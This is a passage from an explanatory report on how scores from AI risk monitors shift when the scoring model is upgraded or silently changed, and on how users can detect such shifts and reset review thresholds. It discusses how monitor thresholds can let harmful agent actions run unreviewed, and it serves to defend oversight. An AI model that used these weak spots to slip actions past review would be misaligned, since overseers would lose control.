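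The anchors partly caused this. With 40 to 80 randomly chosen proposals instead, the map typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average gap. But for Gemma, the map met the two-thirds requirement in only 23% of trials, even with 80 proposals.

The map barely improved the agreement between old and new scores for individual proposals. Even when fitted to the whole pool, it reduced the spread of the differences by less than 8% for both models. For Qwen, much of the remaining difference was noise that no map could remove, since the differences had a reliability of only 0.25 when the researchers repeated the scoring. For Gemma the reliability was 0.81, so most of the remaining differences were real disagreements between the versions.

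Adding the same background facts about each proposal to both versions' prompts didn't solve the problem either. It narrowed the gap by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version on the anchors before using it. The audit needs about 200 calls to the models and asks three questions in order:

1. Has the score stopped telling cases apart? If more than half the scores are identical, or the clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, the user should not deploy the new version.
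2. Do the old and new versions rank the anchors less consistently than either version does on repeated runs? If so, the user should re-score all the cases or keep the old version.
3. Do more than 10% of the anchors move across the decision threshold? If so, the user should fit a map to the anchors.

The researchers chose these limits after seeing results from the three open models, so the two pairs of hosted models they examined later are a better test. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and still separated clean from flawed proposals well. For 12.5% of the anchors, the two versions disagreed on whether the proposal reached the acceptance score of 6, so the audit required a map.

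A larger check on 220 proposals found a shift in the same direction, but at 0.73 standard deviations it was larger than the anchors had indicated. The versions disagreed on 33% of acceptances, and an isotonic map fitted to the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. The other pair, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, differed by 0.42 standard deviations, with Pro more lenient. The audit again indicated that a map was needed, but the researchers didn't check the result on more proposals.

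In these tests, the researchers applied only the limits from the first and third questions. Applying the second as well would have changed the result for the GPT pair. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.85 between the two versions, but 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. Under the published rule, this lower agreement between versions counts as a change of order, so the audit should have recommended re-scoring. A small change of order is probably normal in any upgrade, so a company would do better to count how many of its decisions change than to check whether any ranks have moved.

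The researchers found that about 24 anchors were enough for models that still use their full scale, provided the set was chosen to include both clean and flawed cases. The company would also have to choose harmful anchors deliberately, since a random sample of this size would usually contain none.

### Similar rankings, different verdicts

A much larger shift occurred between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 before it announced its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance, and estimated its percentile among all submissions.

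Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Opus 5.5 accepted 10% of the same papers. The verdict changed from accept to reject for 95 papers and from reject to accept for none. Google's Gemini models showed a similar fall on 60 papers, from 68% to 15%. Noise can't explain changes this large, since rerunning the same version on about two dozen papers changed at most five verdicts.

The rankings changed much less than the share of papers accepted. On another 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance shares differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version had a higher correlation, 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the version change did alter some of the order. But most of the fall in acceptances came from a shift in the scores as a whole.

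Guo tried to fix the scale by stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% of the 24 papers in this test, while Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose to 92%. On the papers both versions reviewed, the gap was 79 points, up from 68 under the original prompt. Stating in a risk scorer's prompt how often actions are harmful may likewise not make its threshold carry over to a new version.

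Setting a separate cut-off for each version made their verdicts agree more often. When Guo took the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles, the Opus versions gave the same verdict on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when using their ratings. They still shared only about 12 of the 17 papers each selected, and their agreement with the human reviewers did not clearly improve.

Part of the change came from the critiques the models wrote before choosing a rating. Guo removed the scores and verdicts from these critiques and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the Opus 4.6 critiques with those from Opus 5.5 lowered the acceptance share by 35 percentage points on average, and the drop was the same when an OpenAI model did the rating. The newer version's critiques listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper against 12. If a new risk scorer also identifies different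 problems, scores for some kinds of action will shift more than others, and a map that uses only the score can't correct for that.

The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, so the ratings had little resolution. The percentiles were more informative. On papers from the previous year, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), while its percentiles reached 0.66. Asking for a finer score may recover some distinctions that a coarse scale hides.

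Guo's paper, dated 17 November 2026, doesn't yet show which model version better predicts the conference's decisions. Guo registered tests of that question in advance and plans to report the results in a revised paper after the decisions come out on 16 December 2026.

### Essay scores and equating

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured five version changes on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

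| Version change | Average shift in points | Correlation with human scores, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 and 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 and 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 and 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 and 0.53 |

The largest shift was 13% of the scale, but the correlation with human scores did not reveal it. Shifting every score by the same amount changes neither correlation nor AUROC. Correlation alone would show a slight improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, even though a student near the pass mark would be much more likely to fail under 4.6.

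Educational testing deals with such shifts by equating, which places scores from two versions on one scale. The simplest method adds the same number to every new score so that the averages match. Linear equating also matches the spread. Suppose the anchor essays average 500 with a standard deviation of 100 under the old version, and 400 with a standard deviation of 80 under the new one. A new score of 480 is one standard deviation above the average, so it becomes 600. Adding 100 points to every score would give 580, and the essay would fail if the pass mark were 600. Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so a new score higher than 70% of the anchors becomes the old score that was higher than 70% of them.

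Sunkavalli equated each model's scores to human scores of the same essays, which also corrects errors that both versions share. Without equating, the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 191 points.

| Method | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Same number added to every score | 10 | 167 |
| Same number added to every score | 30 | 162 |
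| Same number added to every score | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors removed nearly as much error as 100, but most of the error remained because the models and the human graders disagreed about individual essays. Equipercentile equating did worse than the simpler methods because it overfitted the small sample.

Scoring the same essays with Sonnet 4.5 and then with Sonnet 4.6 would make it look as if students had become 133 points worse. Equating the versions by anchoring each to 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and 95% of individual corrections were accurate to within 13 points.

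Decisions at a threshold remained poor. At a pass mark of 600, judged against the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make such decisions alone, even after equating.

The same caution applies to a company that equates a new scorer to the old one to keep using its old recalibration map. If the new scorer ranks actions in a different order, the actions with an equated score of 0.40 are different from before, and their risk may no longer be 4%.

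Detecting a shift takes fewer anchors than correcting individual scores. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that scores 20 essays with both versions and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. For four of the five shifts, it had at least an 86% chance of detection. The fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, needed about 100 essays. The differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the version change. Even with a standard deviation of 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 points, so the monitor could easily miss a 19-point shift.

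### Tests on safety scores

These judges rate papers and essays rather than actions, so their results show what an upgrade can do but not how large the effect would be for a risk scorer. The study closest in subject is *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), in which a guard rated 125 actions by coding agents from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The study weighted overlooking the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary review, the same ratio as in the running example.

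With Claude Haiku as the scoring model, Turan found that the best threshold was 0, which sends every action to a human. With Claude Sonnet, it was 10, which let a few actions run. However, Turan compared a small and a larger model, not two versions of the same one, and ran each only once for this comparison. The test set was also unusually hard, with 83 actions that one author had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The result shows that the best threshold depends on the scoring model, but it is weak evidence about a typical upgrade.

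Safety scores can also become less fine-grained when the scoring model changes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models that check responses for harmful content, one that gives only a label and one that reasons first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A company that upgraded to such a scorer could be left without a usable range in which to set a threshold.

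*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is the most direct test of a frozen safety threshold. It studies a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, with AUROC never changing by more than 0.0058.

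A small shift in scores can greatly change how many harmless actions a strict threshold flags, because the threshold lies in the tail of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the worst case in the study, increases the share flagged to 15%. With 9,900 harmless actions a month, the company's false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,500. Even a shift of 0.33 standard deviations, as large as Qwen's on research proposals, increases the share to 2.3%.

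Shire and Kim also tested ways to detect a change in the false-alarm rate. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A check based on the average and spread of the new scores for harmless prompts caught 92%, and correctly cleared 90% of the cases without such a change.

In the first nine comparisons, re-scoring stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold from the new scores brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The company could do the same with last month's harmless actions. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a threshold-setting method tested on emails, instead calls for a fresh set of legitimate cases after every scorer update. Either way, the harmless cases determine only the false-alarm rate. To measure how much harm the new threshold misses, the company also has to re-score actions it knows were harmful.

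## How often do hosted models change without notice, and how can a user detect it?

The company can correct its threshold after an upgrade by re-scoring its old actions, but only if it knows about the upgrade. Many scorers are hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and which customers call by name over the internet. The provider can replace the model behind a name or change how it runs, and a customer who doesn't know about the change may keep using a threshold that no longer fits.

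### What can change behind one name

The provider may train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers learned in training). To save money, it may also store the weights at a lower numerical precision, which slightly changes the results of the model's calculations. The provider can also change other parts of the service without changing the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists system prompts (instructions that the provider adds to each request), safety classifiers, and the routing that decides which computers handle a request.

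The same model can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have. Together AI states that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b at four-bit precision, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Switching hosts may therefore change a company's risk scores even if the model's name stays the same.

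Routing can also go wrong. In 2025, Anthropic reported three faults that had made Claude Sonnet 4 worse without any change to the interface, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). The problems went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

A company that watches only its average scores could easily miss this kind of fault. Suppose that 16% of the 900 actions that should score 0.40 score 0.25 instead. The average for the group falls only to 0.376, but 144 actions drop below the cut-off of 0.3 and run without review, including about six that are harmful.

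### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A snapshot is a model name tied to one fixed version, and an alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version. Users can't always tell which is which from the name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has no date, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights or configuration, but it may still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model. It says these updates are the most likely cause if a snapshot starts to behave differently.

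OpenAI offers both dated snapshots and aliases such as `chat-latest`. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI records an update to that alias on 24 November 2026, says more will follow regularly, and recommends other models for production use. Abraham and Bucknall report that Google tells customers its auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. They also traced DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

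Calling a snapshot, or "pinning" the model, protects against moving aliases, but only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). The table gives examples of how long snapshots last.

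| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |

Four of the five last between 12 and 16 months. The notice for GPT-4o is half as long as OpenAI promises for generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list of retirements.

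Pinning therefore replaces several small changes with one large one, on a date the provider chooses. A company that pinned GPT-5 and followed OpenAI's recommendation would move straight to GPT-6.1 Sol, skipping every version in between. With 60 days' notice, the operations company could run both scorers on about 20,000 new actions, of which about 200 would be harmful at its base rate of 1%. That is enough for a useful comparison, but only if the company starts as soon as the notice arrives.

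### Two scoring services that changed

OpenAI's moderation service rates text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, violence and illicit instructions. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", so a company that blocks content above its own threshold should expect to adjust it. The page for the *omni-moderation-latest* alias also lists a snapshot dated 26 September 2024, which a customer can call instead to postpone recalibration.

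The moderation service can also score the arguments and outputs of an agent's tool calls. But it looks for harmful content rather than harmful effects, so a command that deletes the wrong database would probably get a low score. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals, not automatic blocking decisions.

A study of Perspective API, a service that rated how toxic a comment was, shows how much such a change can matter. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 short texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020, and kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

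| | Scores from 2020 | Scores from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The number of texts classed as toxic fell by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%, but its counts work out to 46%). About 10,000 texts dropped below the cut-off, while only 232 rose above it. A lower cut-off would probably have restored much of the old result, but a user would first have had to know that the scores had changed. Perspective's maintainers announced some changes in an online group, but said they could not announce every update and that scores might change without warning.

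These shifts undermined published comparisons of language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by how often Perspective rated their output as toxic. It scored each model's output when the model was added, so the scores could come from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the stored output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One rose from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its text. The company would make the same mistake if it scored two agents months apart and attributed the difference in their risk scores to the agents themselves.

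### Measuring changes with token probabilities

Measuring how often hosted models change without notice requires testing many of them repeatedly, so the test must be very cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built one from the probabilities behind a model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of possible tokens with probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities with the text.

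These values fluctuate slightly even if nobody changes the model. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

1. Send the prompt "x" repeatedly in each period, and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities.
2. For every token that appears in the returned lists, average its log-probability in each period. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value on that list.
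3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
4. Shuffle the responses into two random groups, calculate S again, and repeat this many times. If random groups rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Suppose two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5 in the first period, and −0.7 and −1.1 in the second. Then S is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

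To see how sensitive the test was, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, deleting some of their weights, or adding noise. The table compares the test with two others. The costs are for one round of sampling every hour for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUROC for telling altered from original | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
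| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples). It was much worse at detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources and, in this experiment, changed the weights far less.

Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. An hourly test that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time would do so about 88 times a year for a model that never changes. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored real services. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next 24, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about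 2.7, so this rule misses many small changes.

They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, though not all of them for the whole period. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
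| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

On average, an endpoint had a suspected change slightly less than once a year. The differences between providers matter more to a user than this average, though many are based on few events. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, even though anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model. The other three included one on GPT-4o served by Azure, while OpenAI's own endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the earlier 3/n rule for samples with no events, OpenAI's result is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, and with more if endpoints tend to change together.

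No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases therefore remain suspected changes, although the rule makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of them.

A study of GPT-4 found that the share of its code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. As the log-probability paper points out, the study compared two openly different versions, so it is evidence that upgrades can change behaviour, not that a provider made a change secretly. It is nevertheless a well-known example of silent change, and Chishti and colleagues mistakenly write that the fall happened "without any version change".

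### Measuring changes from text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to detect changes from the output text alone, using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

Near-ties between two tokens are useful because a tiny change to the model can break them. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, and other tokens are negligible, the model picks the first with probability σ(d/T), where T is the sampling temperature. At a tie, d is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Suppose a small update raises d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 0.51, and a user would need thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes σ(5) = 0.99, so the model gives almost the same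 answer every time.

The user first sends many very short prompts three times each, at a temperature of 0 or as close to it as the provider allows. A prompt that produces different first tokens is a near-tie, meaning that the model gives its top choices almost equal probability. The user keeps five of these prompts and sends each one 50 times to record how often each answer occurs. For every later check, the user sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that record.

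Three answers are too few to judge any one prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, an alarm that goes off whenever one of them is missing would be wrong in 25% of checks with three answers to a prompt, compared with 0.2% with ten. The researchers reduced these false alarms by averaging over the five prompts. On real services, they also counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

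In laboratory tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. General benchmarks cost even more. One project ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues then used the near-tie method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the average in the log-probability study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because this study chose mostly cheap endpoints, ran for only 23 days and used a different rule.

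At least one of the eight changes was public. On 29 January 2026, Together AI recorded in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have missed the change, because software that requested the old model would have received scores from the new one without an error message.

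The near-tie method does not work on every endpoint. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints, and two others hid the model's first tokens. The method also needs control over the temperature, which Anthropic has removed from the newest version of its interface. Older versions reject any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models.

A user can still compare longer outputs. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and social media posts for *You've Changed*, and measured features such as vocabulary range and emotional tone. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of each feature between two samples. The features could distinguish between different language models, but this is easier than detecting a small update to one model.

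Testing more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one will give a false alarm 64% of the time. Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. For 20 features, this lowers the rate for each to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

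### What providers disclose

Users would need these tests less if providers documented every change. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Documentation of names that a user can pin | 5 |
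| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Changelog notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way to verify that the model being served is the one in its safety report | 0 |

Changelogs usually cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine developers document changes in how an existing version behaves (the paper gives both figures). One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some scores are open to dispute. The study measures what developers disclose, not how often they change their models, so a low score doesn't show that a developer makes silent changes.

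Replicate, a hosting company, shows that better disclosure is technically possible. It identifies each version by a code computed from the version's contents, and customers can keep calling old versions by that code. Most developers offer nothing comparable, and six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive uses that could include it. Customers of these developers largely have to trust that a snapshot is fixed.

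### Changes that matter for a threshold

The tests above detect changes in a model's output, but the company needs to know whether its miss rate or false-alarm rate has changed, and a detected change may affect neither. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Scores can also change without affecting either rate. If every action that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.95, a cut-off of 0.3 still selects the same actions.

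A much smaller change can matter if many actions score close to the cut-off. Suppose a scorer computes its risk score from the probabilities of the labels "high risk" and "low risk", and the cut-off is 0.3. An update lowers the log-probability of the first label by 0.1 and raises that of the second by 0.1, so the log-odds of every score fall by 0.2. Actions that used to score between 0.30 and 0.34 then fall below the cut-off. On these two tokens, S would be 0.1, a tenth of the minimum for an alarm in the study of real services.

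The harm this does depends on how close the scores are to the cut-off. The company's scorer uses only four values, and the nearest one above the cut-off moves from 0.40 to 0.35, so no decision changes. A scorer with finer values might rate 200 actions a month between 0.30 and 0.34, and the same shift would let all of them run without review.

General tests can also miss changes that affect only certain requests. The prompt "x" would not detect a new safety classifier that reacts only to database commands. A few test requests also may not expose a routing fault like Anthropic's. If the fault affected 16% of requests, on average only two or three of the 15 requests in a near-tie check would reach the faulty route.

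Chishti and colleagues recommend testing each kind of risk separately, because a good overall result can hide a failure in one area. They compared seven Claude models by hand on 25 coding prompts and found that database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required strictly formatted data became less reliable. A risk scorer with that fault might return answers that software can't read as scores. The comparison was small and mostly covered openly different models, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

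The company can run a cheap general test every hour and, whenever it detects a change, re-score an anchor set that includes many actions close to the cut-off. If an update moves 5% of these close actions across the cut-off, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one that moved. Repeated runs of one version show how much of this movement is chance, as with the rankings in Zhang and Yang's audit. The company should also re-score the anchors on a regular schedule, because the general test will miss some changes that matter.

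## How can a threshold be kept valid after a change?

Once the company knows that its scorer, agent or domain has changed, it has to decide what to do about its threshold. Some methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on how much harm gets through, but the guarantee assumes that new actions resemble the old ones. If they don't, the company has to repair the map or the threshold. The repairs differ in how many outcomes they need and how they can fail.

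### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps an average loss within a target. The company takes n labelled actions. At any given threshold, a loss is a harmful action that scores too low to be reviewed. The company then picks the most permissive threshold for which

(observed losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With n = 199 and a target of 5%, the threshold can allow at most 9 losses, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%.

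The added 1 stands for the next action, whose outcome is still unknown. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the rule keeps the loss over all n + 1 cases within the target. Suppose someone knew all 200 outcomes and chose the most permissive threshold with at most 10 losses. If the new action is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being a loss is at most 10/200. The company counts the unknown outcome as a loss, so its threshold is never more permissive than the one chosen with all 200 outcomes known.

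The argument requires the 200 actions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The scores don't have to be calibrated or follow a particular distribution.

A 5% target would be useless for a random sample of all the company's actions. Only 1% of them are harmful, so the rule would nearly always let everything run. The company should instead apply the rule to a sample of harmful actions to limit the miss rate. Finding 199 harmful actions would require labeling about 20,000 randomly chosen actions.

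Coarse scores limit the choice of threshold. In the usual month, 6% of harmful actions have a raw score of 0.05, so a sample of 199 harmful actions contains 12 such actions on average. This exceeds the 9 losses allowed, so the company would usually have to review every action. A 10% target allows 19 losses, so the company can usually let actions scored 0.05 run unreviewed and review 4,000 actions.

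The guarantee holds on average over the samples the company might have drawn, so a particular sample can give a threshold that is too permissive. With finely graded scores and a 5% target, nearly half of all samples of 199 harmful actions give a true miss rate above 5%, though typically no higher than 8%. A stricter method, Learn Then Test, guarantees that the true rate is within the target for at least 95% of samples. At the same sample size and target, it allows 4 misses in the sample instead of 9.

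The guarantee also averages over kinds of action. Suppose deletions make up 10% of harmful actions, and the threshold misses half of the harmful deletions but nothing else. The overall miss rate is 5%, which meets the guarantee. If deletions grow to 40% of harmful actions, the miss rate becomes 20%, even though the scorer and the threshold haven't changed. The 199 old actions and the new ones are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies.

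A scorer upgrade also breaks exchangeability, because the 199 old scores come from one version and the new scores from another. The company can restore it by re-scoring the old actions with the new version, and then choose the threshold again. Re-scoring doesn't help with a new agent or tool, since the old sample may contain no actions like the new ones.

Importance weights can extend the guarantee to a known shift. The rule then counts each old action by its weight and replaces the added 1 with the weight of the new action. Suppose the 199 old weights average 1, and the new action is of a kind that is 11 times as common among harmful actions as it used to be. Even with no observed losses, the result is 11/(199 + 11) = 5.2%. The company would therefore have to review every action of that kind, whatever its score.

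In practice, the weights are estimates. *Conformal Risk Control* leaves that case to future research, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that a guarantee for estimated weights would also have to account for estimation error.

### What happened when the data changed

Three studies moved thresholds of this kind to new data. All of them scored text, not agent actions.

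In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked language-model summaries of medical records and research articles. One part of their system highlights source sentences that the summary seems to have wrongly left out. They used Learn Then Test to set its thresholds so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's real omissions go unhighlighted. They then applied the thresholds set on each of five document collections to the other four. The average share left unhighlighted stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other.

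The thresholds carried over safely but inefficiently. On radiology reports, thresholds from the other collections missed only 0.4% to 0.6% of omissions, well below the 15% limit and the 2.1% missed by the reports' own threshold. The low miss rate suggests that reviewers would have had to read more highlighted sentences than needed to meet the limit.

Another part of the system flags unsupported sentences in the summaries. It uses conformal risk control to limit the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence to 15%. When Bedi and colleagues chose the threshold on short documents and applied it to long ones, this share reached 17.5% in one collection of discharge summaries, compared with 12.7% with a random mix of lengths. The model has more chances to make errors in longer documents.

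Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied three small open models that answer a question only if they are confident enough. They allowed at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. They call their method conformal risk control, but it requires a 95% upper limit on the error rate to be below 10%, which makes it closer to Learn Then Test.

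With thresholds chosen on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each, two of three models answered none of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions. The third, Llama, answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% when its threshold was chosen on ARC.

This failure began before the transfer. Salem and colleagues note that these models are too weak on MMLU-Pro to answer more than a tiny share of its questions within the 10% limit. The thresholds were so strict from the start, and they stayed that way when the questions became easier. For the company, the equivalent would be a threshold so low that every action goes to review.

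Their other transfer, between two sets of trivia questions, also produced no answers. They conclude that the two sets are too different, but thresholds chosen with up to 500 labels from the new set produced no answers either. The scores or the models' accuracy on that set are therefore a more likely cause.

Other changes made the thresholds too permissive. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, one model's error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. More formal wording had hardly any effect (7.8%). In a separate test, they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, and the same model exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without any shift. The harder questions therefore don't account for all of the 47%.

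| Study and change | Limit | Average rate without the change | Average rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, omissions, new collection | 15% | 2% to 10% | 0.4% to 15.5% |
| Bedi and colleagues, unsupported sentences, short to long documents | 15% | 6% to 13% | 5% to 17.5% |
| Salem and colleagues, new prompt | 10% | 7.3% | 7.8% to 20.3% |
| Salem and colleagues, more hard questions | 10% | 5% to 7% | 5% to 10% |

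The margin below the limit explains much of the difference. On doctor-patient dialogues, the omission miss rate rose about five points, from 5.2% with the collection's own threshold to 10.4% with one from radiology reports, but stayed far below the limit. The rate for unsupported sentences in discharge summaries also rose about five points, but it started only 2.3 points below the limit, so it went over. The thresholds from Learn Then Test had more room because the method requires confidence in almost every sample, not just a good average. That room was a by-product of caution about small samples, and it protects against a shift only if the shift is small enough.

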